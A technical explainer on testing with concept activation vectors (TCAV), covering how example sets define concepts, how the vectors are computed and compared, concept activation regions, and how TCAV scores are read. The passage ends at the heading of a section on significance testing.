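# Defining a concept by example inputs to explain a neural network

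## What does it mean to define a concept by examples?

A person who wants to know whether a neural network relies on a concept, such as stripes, can define the concept by giving examples of it. The person collects a positive set of inputs that show stripes and a negative set of inputs to compare them with. They use the difference in the network's responses to the two sets to derive a direction or region that represents the concept, then check whether the network's predictions depend on it. The best-studied method of this kind is testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), which Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues introduced in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017). Most of the evidence about such methods comes from image classifiers.

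### The network and its numbers

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a score, or logit, for each class on a fixed list, such as the thousand classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of 1.2 million labelled photographs. It predicts the class with the highest logit. The network computes the logits from the pixels through a series of layers. Each layer takes the numbers from the layer before, forms many weighted sums of them, and passes each sum through a simple function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. A training algorithm sets the weights by running labelled pictures through the network, measuring the error, and adjusting each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. TCAV works on a trained network and does not change its weights.

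An input's activation at a layer is the list of numbers the layer computes for that input. A list of *m* numbers is a point in an *m*-dimensional space, called the layer's activation space. Each number belongs to one unit, or neuron. In convolutional networks, the classic design for images, a unit is a small filter that the network applies at every position in the picture, so each unit produces a map of values.

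A linear classifier is a much simpler device. It multiplies each entry of a list **z** by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and answers yes if the total is positive:

$$\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{z} + b > 0$$

The boundary between yes and no is a straight line with two entries and a flat surface with *m* entries. The weight vector **v** is perpendicular to this boundary and points towards the yes side. Researchers often train linear classifiers on activations to see whether two groups of inputs land in different parts of the activation space, and a classifier used this way is called a probe.

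### Why pixels are the wrong vocabulary

We might ask whether a network that recognises zebras does so by their stripes. Its training data had the label "zebra" but no label "striped", and no single pixel is a stripe. Kim and colleagues describe this mismatch between the network's representation and human concepts as one between two vector spaces. The network's state is represented in a space $E_m$, whose basis vectors correspond to pixels and activations. People think in a space $E_h$, whose basis vectors correspond to concepts that nobody has listed. An interpretation is a function $g: E_m \to E_h$. It need not capture everything the network does, and it will never cover every human concept.

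An older approach, the saliency map, shades each pixel by how strongly a small change to it would affect the class score. The map for a zebra photograph may highlight the animal's flank without showing whether the network is responding to the stripes, the contrast of black and white, or the outline of a horse-like body. Kim and colleagues trained networks on pictures with a caption printed at the bottom, then tested them on uncaptioned pictures to determine whether each relied on the object or the caption. They asked 50 people to judge the same thing from saliency maps. People answered correctly 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and they were very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right.

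The same gap exists wherever experts have their own vocabulary. A doctor who grades diabetic eye disease looks for microaneurysms and laser scars, and wants to know whether a grading network responds to them. A heat map shows which areas of the retinal image influenced the grade, but it doesn't identify which of these signs, if any, the network responded to.

### Four ways to fix a concept

The easiest way to define a concept by examples is to use one that someone has already labelled. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, studied methods that run a network on a labelled dataset and relate its outputs to the labels. One such explanation represents the prediction "bedroom" as a weighted sum of 37 concepts, with bed at +4.2 and coffee table at −1.5. The user only has to choose a dataset to learn which of its concepts are associated with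 a class. The most common choice is Broden, which has more than 1,100 labels. These include textures such as stripes but not the irregular border of a skin lesion, so a user who cares about that concept must pay for annotation or look elsewhere.

Another approach starts with one unit in the network and looks for a label that fits it. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, built Broden, a collection of annotated pictures, for this purpose. For each unit, they marked the regions of each picture where its activation was in its top 0.5%, and compared them with the regions that annotators had outlined for each concept. The match score is the total area of overlap across the collection divided by the total combined area of the two sets of regions, and a unit counts as a detector for a concept when the score exceeds 0.04. This method identifies which concepts in a given vocabulary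 a unit responds to. It requires pixel-level annotation for most kinds of concept and, as Bau and colleagues acknowledge, cannot find a concept missing from the vocabulary. Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, likens this limitation to the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's "bad lot" argument that the best hypothesis from a limited list may still be false, because the list may not include the true one.

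It is also unclear how often a concept corresponds to a single unit. When Bau and colleagues randomly rotated the activation space of one layer, which preserves all the information in it, the number of distinct concepts matched to units fell by 80%, so the units are far from arbitrary directions. But Freiesleben (2023) points out in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* that only about a quarter of the labelled concepts match any unit, and that up to 37 units in one network share the label "airplane". The labels also depend on the data used to assign them. When Ramaswamy and colleagues labelled 123 units twice, using two different parts of the Broden dataset, 60 of them received very different labels. One unit was labelled "pool table" the first time and "horse" the second.

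A user with no particular concept in mind can use an algorithm to find candidates. One option is a sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that learns to rebuild each activation from a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. It needs many inputs but no concept labels. *Discover-then-Name* (2024) trains one on CLIP, a model that places images and texts in a common space, and then names the features with words from a large vocabulary. In *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), features found this way in a vision model matched human-labelled categories better on almost all measures than those found by older techniques such as clustering. The user then has to decide what each feature means. Hu, Jiang and colleagues also note in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) that the same activations can be decomposed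 in other ways, and that individual features can differ from one trained autoencoder to the next.

A user who already has a concept in mind, such as stripes, can define it by collecting pictures of it. Kim and colleagues did this for some concepts with 30 images each from a search engine. The concept need not appear in the network's labels or training data. The user needs little knowledge of machine learning, but does need a hypothesis about which concept matters. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes this as a real restriction when nobody can list the relevant visual cues in advance. Freiesleben adds that the method cannot be used for concepts that people lack, since someone has to supply examples of them. *Position* (2025) distinguishes known concepts, which are inputs to the analysis, from unknown ones, which are its outputs. Sparse autoencoders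 have done worse than simpler baselines at acting on known concepts, but the paper defends them as tools for discovering unknown ones.

Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) observe in *Probing the Probes* that researchers often scrutinise discovered concepts, which come without names, but rarely question concepts they defined themselves. For example, a user who labels a folder of examples "stripes" may then assume that every result is about stripes.

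### What a set of examples leaves open

Suppose the positive set $P$ contains photographs of zebras, tigers and striped shirts, and the negative set $N$ contains random photographs. Stripes separate the two sets, but other properties may well separate them too, such as a high-contrast repeating pattern, a patterned surface of any sort, or a covering that some creature grows or wears. Let $H(P, N)$ be the collection of properties that every input in $P$ has and every input in $N$ lacks. The user means one member of $H$, but the photographs don't determine which one.

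Further examples can only shrink $H$. A striped deckchair among the positives removes "grown or worn by a creature". A chessboard among the negatives removes "high-contrast repeating pattern", and a floral curtain removes "patterned surface". Adding more zebras to the positives could not have removed either of these last two, because every zebra has both properties. For this reason, Kim and colleagues compared striped textures with dotted and meshed ones in many of their experiments, so that the mere presence of texture could not separate the sets. But no finite number of examples is sure to reduce $H$ to a single property. Real classifiers make this worse because they also give weight to properties that have exceptions but are more common among the positives.

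A set of examples does not settle which concept it defines. Räz explains this with Gottlob Frege's distinction between the extension of a concept, which is the collection of things that fall under it, and its meaning. An example set is a small part of an extension, and many meanings fit it. Freiesleben describes a user who wants to define "basketball" but whose basketballs are the only orange objects in the collection, so the result may represent "orange". Even a single well-marked region of an image is ambiguous, in the way W. V. Quine described for words. Räz suggests that where a person sees an aeroplane, the network may respond to a shiny tube with horizontal bars. Räz grants that user-chosen sets reduce the difficulty, since in principle there is no limit to how many and how varied the instances can be.

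The ambiguity shows up in measurements. Kim and colleagues derived a direction from photographs of chief executives and used it to rank pictures of stripes. The top three were pinstripes, because the direction had also captured the executives' suits. Ramaswamy and colleagues took 32 concepts that have the same name in two labelled collections and computed a direction for each concept from each collection. The two directions for a concept had an average cosine similarity of about 0.08, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular, so a shared name evidently does little to fix the direction. Within each collection, the directions still picked out their concepts reasonably well. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the low similarity comes from the different make-up of the collections; dogs, for example, appear in 12% of the pictures in one and 0.5% in the other.

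Fitting the examples doesn't show that a classifier has found the intended concept. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues trained linear classifiers on 50 positive and 50 negative pictures for each of 148 concepts, and every one sorted its training pictures perfectly. An activation in their network has far more entries than there were pictures, so many different directions would have separated them. Kim and colleagues warn that even two random sets of photographs yield a direction. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues use the term "concept alignment" for the degree to which a direction captures the intended concept rather than something correlated with it.

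### Encoding a concept and using it

Even if the sets isolate stripes, the user may still confuse whether the network *encodes* stripes with whether it *uses* them. A network encodes stripes at some layer if the activations there carry the information, so that a probe can tell new striped pictures from new unstriped ones. It uses stripes to recognise zebras if the zebra score depends on that information. Freiesleben requires both, defining part of a model as representing a concept only if it is active when the concept is present and if removing or altering that part removes or changes the concept's role in the prediction.

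A network can encode a concept without using it, so a probe can find concepts that the network's task doesn't require. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained models to decide whether one sentence follows from another. For some models, they kept only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so that tense could not help with the task. They then trained a probe to recover tense from the models' activations. For the simplest model, which adds up word vectors, the probe was right 82.2% of the time, compared with 82.4% for the same model trained on an equal amount of mixed data and 50% for guessing. Much of the information came from the word vectors, which had been trained earlier. In a separate comparison, starting from random vectors cut the probe's accuracy from 84% to 60%.

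A network can also fail to use information it needs. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) studies language models that miscount the letters in a word. Probes recovered the count with over 80% accuracy at most layers, and earlier layers contained the correct count even when the model gave a wrong one.

According to *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022), being able to extract a property is therefore necessary but not sufficient for the network to use it. To show that the network uses the property, researchers have to change the activations. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) removes a property from the activations and measures how performance on the main task changes. TCAV tests whether the zebra score rises when the activation for a zebra image moves slightly in the direction for stripes.

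If the example sets fit more than one concept, a test of whether the model uses the concept is ambiguous in the same way. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022) describes a hypothetical model that responds only to an animal's colour, and a collection with equal numbers of cats and dogs in which 90% of the cats are white and 90% of the dogs are black. A direction learned from the cats may lie close to the direction for white, so TCAV could indicate that the concept "cat" matters to the model. The model's output would change along that direction, but the user would be wrong to call it "cat".

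## How do two sets of examples become a direction in the network?

A concept activation vector (CAV) is a direction in a layer's activation space that points from the negative set towards the positive set. Kim and colleagues obtain one by training a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart. To make a CAV for stripes, a user would:

1. choose a layer of the trained network;
2. run every striped and every random picture through the network and record the activation at that layer;
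3. arrange each activation as a single list of numbers, by flattening or pooling it;
4. train a linear classifier to separate the striped lists from the random ones;
5. take the classifier's weight vector **v**, scaled to length one, as the CAV;
6. check the classifier on pictures that it did not see in training.

The choice of layer matters because layers encode different things. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) note in *Navigating Neural Space* that networks tend to pick up colours and edges in early layers and more abstract concepts nearer the output. Even among textures, how well a CAV detects one relative to the others can depend on the layer. In *FastCAV*, Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues (2025) trained ResNet50, a common convolutional network with four blocks of layers, and ranked texture concepts by how early in training and how accurately a CAV could detect them. "Wave" ranked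 first in the first block and 32nd in the last, while "lined" stayed near the top throughout. A user who doesn't know which layer to choose can compute a CAV at several.

Each unit in a convolutional layer produces a map of values, and flattening and pooling are two ways to turn these maps into a single list of numbers. The last convolutional layer of ResNet50 has 2,048 units, each with a 7 by 7 map. Flattening, which Kim and colleagues use, strings all the values together into a list of 7 × 7 × 2,048 = 100,352 numbers. Pooling replaces each map with one number, such as its average, which leaves 2,048. The pooled list is easier to work with but no longer records where in the picture a unit responded. With a flattened list, the classifier can give the same unit different weights at the top left and the bottom right, so the position of the stripes in the example pictures can affect the CAV.

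The weight vector is perpendicular to the boundary. It is a natural choice of direction because a small step along it raises the classifier's output more than an equally long step in any other direction. The CAV does not include the constant *b* because *b* shifts the boundary without turning it.

### Why perfect training accuracy means little

Suppose the user has 60 striped and 60 random pictures, and flattens the activations of that ResNet50 layer. Label the striped pictures $t_i = +1$ and the random ones $t_i = -1$. A classifier that reproduces every label exactly must satisfy

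$$\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{z}_i + b = t_i \qquad \text{for } i = 1, \dots, 120.$$

This is a system of 120 equations with 100,353 unknowns. Unless the activations line up in some special way, it has infinitely many solutions whatever the labels are. The user could shuffle the labels at random and still train a classifier that makes no mistakes on these examples. Cover's theorem, from the 1960s, shows that a flat boundary in *m* dimensions can separate up to *m* + 1 points in general position under every possible labelling. With twice that many points, it can separate them under half of all labellings.

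The real test of a classifier is on new pictures, where one trained on shuffled labels would get about 50% right. On 120 test pictures, a guessing classifier will usually score between 41% and 59%. Schmalwasser and colleagues computed CAVs from 60 of the Broden dataset's 120 pictures for each texture concept and kept the other 60 for testing. Across eight image models, the CAVs' average accuracy on the held-out pictures was between 82% and 95%. The sets must therefore differ in some repeatable way, though that difference need not be the concept the user had in mind.

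Low held-out accuracy is harder to interpret because it can have several causes. The network may not have sufficiently learned the concept, which is how Schmalwasser and colleagues interpret it. The user may also have too few examples, or the network may encode the concept in a way that no flat boundary can capture.

### Four ways to compute the vector

Many directions separate the training examples perfectly, so the CAV depends on the rule for choosing among them. In the formulas below, $n_P$ and $n_N$ are the sizes of the positive and negative sets, $n$ is their sum, and $\bar{\mathbf{z}}_P$ and $\bar{\mathbf{z}}_N$ are the average activations of the two sets.

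**Logistic regression** treats the classifier's output as a statement about probability. It sets the probability that an input belongs to the positive set at $1/(1+e^{-(\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{z}+b)})$ and looks for the weights that make the observed labels most likely:

$$\min_{\mathbf{v},b}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\!\left(1+e^{-t_i(\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{z}_i+b)}\right) + \lambda\lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert^2$$

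The term with $\lambda$ penalises long weight vectors. Without it, the problem has no solution when the sets are perfectly separable, because making **v** longer always improves the fit.

**A linear support vector machine (SVM)** uses a different penalty for errors:

$$\min_{\mathbf{v},b}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max\!\left(0,\; 1-t_i(\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{z}_i+b)\right) + \lambda\lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert^2$$

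Examples that lie far enough on the correct side of the boundary add nothing to the sum, so the direction depends only on the others, called support vectors. When there are few examples and many dimensions, most examples are support vectors. Schmalwasser and colleagues trained SVMs on 50 concept pictures and 50 random ones in seven models. Between 52% and 88% of the concept pictures were support vectors, as were between 79% and almost 100% of the random ones. Pahde and colleagues describe the SVM as the most common choice for computing CAVs.

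**The difference of means** needs no classifier:

$$\mathbf{v} = \bar{\mathbf{z}}_P - \bar{\mathbf{z}}_N$$

In *α-TCAV*, Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) trace the use of this vector as a CAV to a 2019 dissertation by Tyler Martin and Adrian Weller. Pahde and colleagues derive the same formula, which they call PatternCAV, by reversing the classification problem. For each entry of the activation, they fit a straight line that predicts the entry from the label, whereas a classifier predicts the label from the activation. If the label is 0 for negatives and 1 for positives, the best-fitting line passes through the entry's average over the negatives at 0 and its average over the positives at 1. The line's slope is therefore the difference between the two averages, and the slopes for all entries form the vector above.

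**FastCAV**, the method of Schmalwasser and colleagues, starts from the average activation of all the examples together, $\bar{\mathbf{z}}$, and points from there to the average of the positives:

$$\mathbf{v} = \bar{\mathbf{z}}_P - \bar{\mathbf{z}}$$

They motivate it with the idea that networks store features as nearly perpendicular directions, but it turns out to be the difference of means at another length. The overall average is $\bar{\mathbf{z}} = (n_P\bar{\mathbf{z}}_P + n_N\bar{\mathbf{z}}_N)/n$, and substituting this gives

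$$\bar{\mathbf{z}}_P - \bar{\mathbf{z}} = \frac{n_N}{n}\left(\bar{\mathbf{z}}_P - \bar{\mathbf{z}}_N\right).$$

With sets of equal size, FastCAV is half the difference of means, so the two are identical once scaled to length one, as Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025) point out in *Concept Activation Vectors*. Evidence about one is therefore evidence about the other. The paper also shows that, for balanced sets, ridge regression gives the same direction when its penalty is very strong. Ridge regression fits the labels by least squares with a penalty on the length of **v**, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of that penalty. A classifier-based CAV can therefore move towards the difference of means as the user increases $\lambda$.

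### What FastCAV saves, and what it changes

Averaging requires one pass through the activations, while a typical SVM routine goes through them repeatedly. Schmalwasser and colleagues found FastCAV 46.4 times faster than an SVM on average, and up to 63.6 times. They tested the image model EVA-02-L/14, whose activations have more than a million entries in the last layer before the output. Computing one CAV in that layer took 6.1 seconds with FastCAV and 252 seconds with the SVM. Kim and colleagues typically compute 500 CAVs for a concept, each against a different random set, which at these rates would take about 51 minutes with FastCAV and 35 hours with the SVM. In a smaller comparison, ridge regression was the fastest classifier but still took between 20 and 56 times as long as FastCAV.

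The speed comes with little change in average accuracy. For each of the seven models where both methods finished, the average accuracies of FastCAV and the SVM over all the layers tested were within three percentage points of each other. FastCAV was more accurate for 43.6% of the CAVs and the SVM for 36.9%, with ties for the rest. Large gaps were rare, but in one layer of the image model ViT-B/16, the SVM separated a concept with 95% accuracy and FastCAV with only 55%, barely better than guessing. Schmalwasser and colleagues suspect that in such cases the means of the two sets are close together compared with the spread of the examples.

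The vectors are less similar than the accuracies. The cosine similarity between FastCAV and SVM vectors, averaged over all layers, was between 0.81 and 0.90 depending on the model, and between 0.68 and 0.89 in the last layer before the output. These values are high, since two random directions in 100,000 dimensions typically have a cosine within a few thousandths of zero. But a cosine of 0.9 still corresponds to an angle of 26 degrees, and 0.68 to 47 degrees. Schmalwasser and colleagues nonetheless obtained similar rankings of concepts when they used the two kinds of vector to explain a network's predictions. FastCAV's vectors varied less from one random set to another than the SVM vectors did.

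### Why a classifier and the difference of means can disagree

A layer with just two units is enough to show where such an angle can come from. Suppose stripes raise the average activation of unit 1 by 1 and leave unit 2 unchanged. The difference of means is then (1, 0). Suppose also that both units respond to the brightness of the picture, which has nothing to do with stripes. Their values rise and fall together within each set, with covariance matrix

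$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1.1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1.1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Each unit has a variance of 1.1, and the correlation between them is about 0.91. If the noise is Gaussian and has the same covariance in both sets, the direction that separates them best is the one that the statistician Ronald Fisher's discriminant analysis gives:

$$\mathbf{v} \propto \Sigma^{-1}(\boldsymbol{\mu}_P-\boldsymbol{\mu}_N) = \frac{1}{0.21}\begin{pmatrix} 1.1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1.1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} \propto \begin{pmatrix} 1.1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

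Here $\boldsymbol{\mu}_P$ and $\boldsymbol{\mu}_N$ are the true means of the two groups. The resulting direction is about 42 degrees from the difference of means.

The negative weight on unit 2 helps classification. Unit 2 carries no information about stripes by itself, but it measures brightness, and subtracting it from unit 1 cancels most of the noise. Along (1, 0), the means are 1 apart and the standard deviation is 1.05, so the best threshold classifies 68% of inputs correctly. Along (1.1, −1), the means are 1.1 apart and the standard deviation is 0.48, so the best threshold classifies 87% correctly.

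The same weight misleads someone who wants to know how stripes affect the network. Moving an activation along (1.1, −1) lowers unit 2, which adding stripes to a picture would not do. Suppose a class score rises with unit 2 and doesn't depend on unit 1. Stripes then have no effect on the score. The difference of means correctly gives a concept sensitivity of zero, meaning that the score doesn't change along that CAV, but the classifier's CAV gives a negative sensitivity, as if stripes lowered the score.

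The two directions are the same when the noise is uncorrelated and equally strong in every direction, because $\Sigma$ is then a multiple of the identity matrix. Schmalwasser and colleagues use this assumption to link FastCAV to Fisher's method. They then link it to the SVM, because the SVM's solution matches that of Fisher's method applied to the support vectors alone. They acknowledge that the assumption is strong and unlikely to hold in practice.

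Using Fisher's full formula instead is hard with so few examples. The covariance matrix for ResNet50's last convolutional layer has about five billion distinct entries, and a user might have 120 pictures to estimate them from. When Schmalwasser and colleagues tried the formula on eight models, its average accuracy ranged from 63% to 90%, compared with 83% to 97% for FastCAV, though it did better than FastCAV on one model.

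Pahde and colleagues analyse this divergence using a distinction from brain imaging research. A filter is a set of weights for extracting a signal from measurements, while a pattern describes how the signal appears in them. A classifier's weight vector is a filter, and it depends on both the signal and distractors, their term for any variation in the activations unrelated to the concept label. They prove that, among weight vectors with the same gap between the two means, the one with the least noise has the highest expected likelihood in logistic regression. A similar result holds for SVMs with large enough samples. In their two-unit model, that vector tilts away from the true direction whenever the noise in the two units is correlated. With noise at 45 degrees and a small amount of independent noise, their formula gives the same (1.1, −1) as above.

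Differences in scale between units can also make the classifier's vector point away from the difference of means. Suppose the means differ by (1, 1) and the noise is the same in both units, so that both vectors point along (1, 1). Multiplying every value of unit 1 by 10 changes the difference of means to (10, 1). An unpenalised logistic regression offsets the larger values with a smaller weight, so its vector becomes (0.1, 1), about 79 degrees from the difference of means. Rescaling all units to a common range before training reduces this problem, but Pahde and colleagues observe that people computing CAVs commonly skip it.

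### Which direction is closer to the concept?

To test this on real networks, Pahde and colleagues made pairs of pictures that differed only in the concept: skin lesions with and without a printed timestamp, hand X-rays at normal and raised brightness, and synthetic birds with one body part swapped. They treated the change in activation from one picture to the other as the concept's true direction for that pair. In all 13 convolutional layers of the network VGG16, and for all three datasets, the difference of means had a higher average cosine similarity with these true directions than the SVM's vector did. The SVM's vector was better at separating pictures with the concept from pictures without it. Rescaling the units brought the SVM's vector closer to the true directions, but the difference of means was still closer.

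This comparison suits the difference of means. If the positive and negative sets are otherwise alike, the difference between their means estimates the average displacement, which the test uses as the correct answer. That is reasonable for a user who asks how the network would respond if stripes were added, but less relevant to a user who wants to detect stripes. Pahde and colleagues themselves recommend classifier-based CAVs for deciding whether a concept is present.

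The choice also affects explanations. One of their tests used synthetic birds of ten classes, each defined by one part, such as its wings or beak, while the other parts varied at random. A network that classifies the birds correctly has to use the defining part, so the TCAV score, the share of a class's pictures whose concept sensitivity is positive, should be far from the neutral value of 0.5. The difference of means gave scores as far from 0.5 as possible in all three networks tested, while the classifier-based CAVs did so only in ResNet18. However, scores of 0 and 1 are equally far from 0.5, so a CAV that gets the sign wrong for every picture would also pass this test.

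Pahde and colleagues then tried to make networks ignore an unwanted concept by training them further with a penalty on sensitivity along its CAV. VGG16 had learned to use the timestamps in the skin pictures, and a heat-map method assigned 62% of the relevance to the timestamps. This share fell to 55% after correction with an SVM's CAV, and to 26% with the difference of means. The other two networks showed much smaller gains. For ResNet18, the share fell from 30% to 29% with the SVM and to 28% with the difference of means.

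The difference of means is robust only to variation that is unrelated to the label. If most of the striped pictures also show animals and most of the random ones don't, the resulting CAV will mix stripes with animals. Fixing this requires better example sets rather than a different estimator.

### Concepts that no single direction captures

All four estimators assume that one direction can represent the concept. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022) argue in *Concept Activation Regions* that nothing in a network's training guarantees this. They consider a network that classifies tigers, lions, cows and zebras. Its last layers have to make the four classes linearly separable, but training doesn't require them to make striped and unstriped animals linearly separable.

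Suppose the four classes sit at the corners of a square in a two-unit layer, with tigers at (1, 1), zebras at (−1, −1), lions at (1, −1) and cows at (−1, 1). A straight line can separate any one corner from the other three, so the network can recognise each animal. But the striped animals occupy opposite corners, so no straight line separates them from the unstriped animals. The difference of means gives no direction here, because both sets average to (0, 0) and the vector between them has length zero. The layer still distinguishes striped animals from unstriped ones, since the two groups occupy different corners.

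Crabbé and van der Schaar therefore represent a concept as a region of activation space, which they call a concept activation region (CAR). They start with a kernel, a function $\kappa(\mathbf{z},\mathbf{z}')$ that is large when two activations are close together and small when they are far apart. For equal sets of $N$ positives $\mathbf{p}_i$ and $N$ negatives $\mathbf{q}_i$, the concept density at a point **z** is

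$$\rho(\mathbf{z}) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\kappa(\mathbf{z},\mathbf{p}_i) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\kappa(\mathbf{z},\mathbf{q}_i).$$

The density is positive where positive examples dominate the neighbourhood, and close to zero far from all examples. Crabbé and van der Schaar train a support vector machine with the same kernel and define the concept's region as the set of points it labels positive. They could have used all points with positive density instead, but each evaluation would then involve every example, while the support vector machine keeps only some of them. Its boundary can be curved, and in the square the region could be two separate patches, one around the tigers and one around the zebras.

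One study compared curved concept regions with linear CAV classifiers on three networks: one that reads handwritten digits, one that labels heartbeats as normal or abnormal, and one that identifies 200 species of bird. The concepts included loops in digits and wing colours in birds. For each concept, the study trained both kinds of classifier on 200 positive and 200 negative examples and tested them on held-out ones. The curved classifiers were substantially more accurate, especially in the last layers. This fits Cover's theorem, because the early layers of these networks have many dimensions, which makes linear separation easy, while the last layers have far fewer, about as many as there are examples in a set.

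A curved boundary has no single perpendicular direction, so Crabbé and van der Schaar replace the TCAV score with a TCAR score, the share of a class's inputs whose activations fall inside the concept's region. They compared both scores with the share of each class's inputs that show the concept according to human labels. TCAR correlated more strongly with the human labels than TCAV did on all three datasets, at 1.00 versus 0.60 on digits, 0.99 versus 0.74 on heartbeats, and 0.86 versus 0.52 on birds. TCAV also linked the American crow class to yellow wings, which crows do not have.

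These correlations show that regions are good at locating a concept, but they are not a fair comparison of the two scores, because TCAR measures how often a class's activations encode the concept, while TCAV tests whether the class score depends on it. A high TCAR score for the wing colour of crows could therefore be correct even if the network did not use that colour.

It is also unclear how often users need a curved boundary. Crabbé and van der Schaar used a linear kernel, which gives a flat boundary, to study a network that predicts deaths from prostate cancer. They still identified the five grades doctors use for these tumours with 90% to 100% accuracy on held-out patients.

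A concept gradient keeps the curved classifier but still gets a direction from it at each input. This direction is the gradient of the classifier's output with respect to the activation, so moving the activation that way raises the output fastest. In the square, it could point towards the tiger cluster for a lion near the tigers and towards the zebra cluster for a lion near the zebras. If the classifier is linear, the gradient is **v** everywhere, and the method reduces to an ordinary CAV.

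In *Concept Boundary Vectors*, Walker (2024) still uses a single direction but bases it on the border between two concepts. An algorithm finds pairs of activations, one from each concept, that are close neighbours across the border. Walker draws an arrow from the negative to the positive activation in each pair, then fits a vector that matches the directions of all these arrows as closely as possible. In a small network for handwritten digits, with each digit as a concept, a step along the boundary vector almost always raised the target digit's score more than a step along a classifier's CAV did. Boundary vectors also combined better than CAVs. Adding the vector from one digit to a second and the vector from the second to a third more often gave a result that resembled the vector from the first to the third.

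Walker did not include the difference of means, which would have been hard to beat on that last test because differences between averages add up exactly. The computation needed to search for neighbours also grows with the square of the number of examples, which makes large sets slow to process. In a larger image model, the search found fewer and fewer pairs in later layers, and Walker warns that the vector may then fit those few pairs too closely.

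## How is that direction used to explain a prediction?

TCAV checks whether the zebra logit rises when the activation of a zebra picture moves slightly along the CAV for stripes. Let $f(\mathbf{x})$ be the activation of a picture **x** at the chosen layer, and let $h_k$ stand for the later layers, which turn this activation into the logit for class *k*. With the CAV **v** scaled to length one, Kim and colleagues define the concept sensitivity as

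$$S_k(\mathbf{x}) = \lim_{\varepsilon\to 0}\frac{h_k(f(\mathbf{x})+\varepsilon\mathbf{v})-h_k(f(\mathbf{x}))}{\varepsilon} = \nabla h_k(f(\mathbf{x}))\cdot\mathbf{v}.$$

The gradient $\nabla h_k$ lists how fast the logit changes with each entry of the activation. Standard software computes it with the same backward pass that training uses. Li explains in the textbook chapter *Detecting Concepts* that the sensitivity is positive when the angle between the gradient and the CAV is less than 90 degrees, and negative when it is more. The sensitivity is zero at exactly 90 degrees, even if a probe can separate striped from unstriped pictures perfectly. *ICON decomposition* (2026) gives this as the reason for using CAVs rather than probes alone, but adds that a concept's score also includes the contribution of any concept correlated with it.

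### From five pictures to one score

The later layers contain functions such as the one that replaces negative values with zero, so the gradient usually differs from picture to picture. Suppose that the layer has two units, that the CAV for stripes is (0.8, 0.6), and that the user has five zebra pictures:

| Zebra picture | Gradient of the zebra logit | Concept sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.5, 0) | 0.4 + 0 = 0.4 |
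| 2 | (0.5, −0.5) | 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 |
| 3 | (1, −1) | 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 |
| 4 | (0, 0.5) | 0 + 0.3 = 0.3 |
| 5 | (−4, 2) | −3.2 + 1.2 = −2.0 |

The TCAV score is the share of the class's pictures $X_k$ with positive sensitivity:

$$\text{TCAV}_k = \frac{|\{\mathbf{x}\in X_k : S_k(\mathbf{x})>0\}|}{|X_k|}$$

The score here is 4/5, or 0.8. Schnoor and colleagues interpret a score near 1 as a mostly positive influence on the class, near 0.5 as neutral, and near 0 as mostly negative. The neutral value is 0.5 because a random direction is as likely to raise the logit for a given picture as to lower it.

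A concept with no effect on any picture would score 0, the same as one that always lowers the logit, because a sensitivity of exactly zero counts as not positive. A score of 0.5 could also come from strong effects in opposite directions, for example if stripes raised the zebra logit in close-ups and lowered it in pictures of distant herds.

Keeping only the sign discards the size of the effect. In the table, the average sensitivity is −0.2, so moving all five activations by the same small step would lower the zebra logit on average, although a reader might infer a positive influence from the score of 0.8. A concept with sensitivities ten times as large would also score 0.8. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that users could choose a measure that takes size into account, and the software library Captum lets users aggregate by sign or by magnitude, according to its tutorial *TCAV NLP*. But a single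 picture, such as the fifth, can dominate an average. Averages also depend on the scale of the activations and logits, which makes them hard to compare across networks.

When sensitivities are close to zero, small changes in the CAV can flip their signs. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) warn in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* that a user may get a score of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in another.

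The score also means something different at the end of the network. After ResNet50's last convolutional layer, the network only averages each map and takes weighted sums of the averages. The gradient of the zebra logit is then the same for every picture, so a CAV has positive sensitivity for either all of them or none, and its score must be 1 or 0. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, therefore advise against using TCAV at such layers. *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (2026) uses TCAV there and averages the score over several CAVs. An average of 0.8 then means that 80% of the CAVs had positive sensitivity, and does not measure differences between pictures.

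Even a score of 1 doesn't show that the concept fully explains the prediction. Yeh and colleagues point out that a user may find several concepts that are mildly related to a class and miss the main one. They describe a completeness score for a set of concepts, which uses a second model that classifies pictures based only on how strongly their activations match each CAV. The score is this model's accuracy above chance divided by the original network's. Their example is a network that detects whether an odd number of its on-off inputs are on. Completeness is 1 when every input is included as a concept, but leaving out any one lowers it to 0 because the remaining inputs predict the answer no better than chance.

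### The significance test

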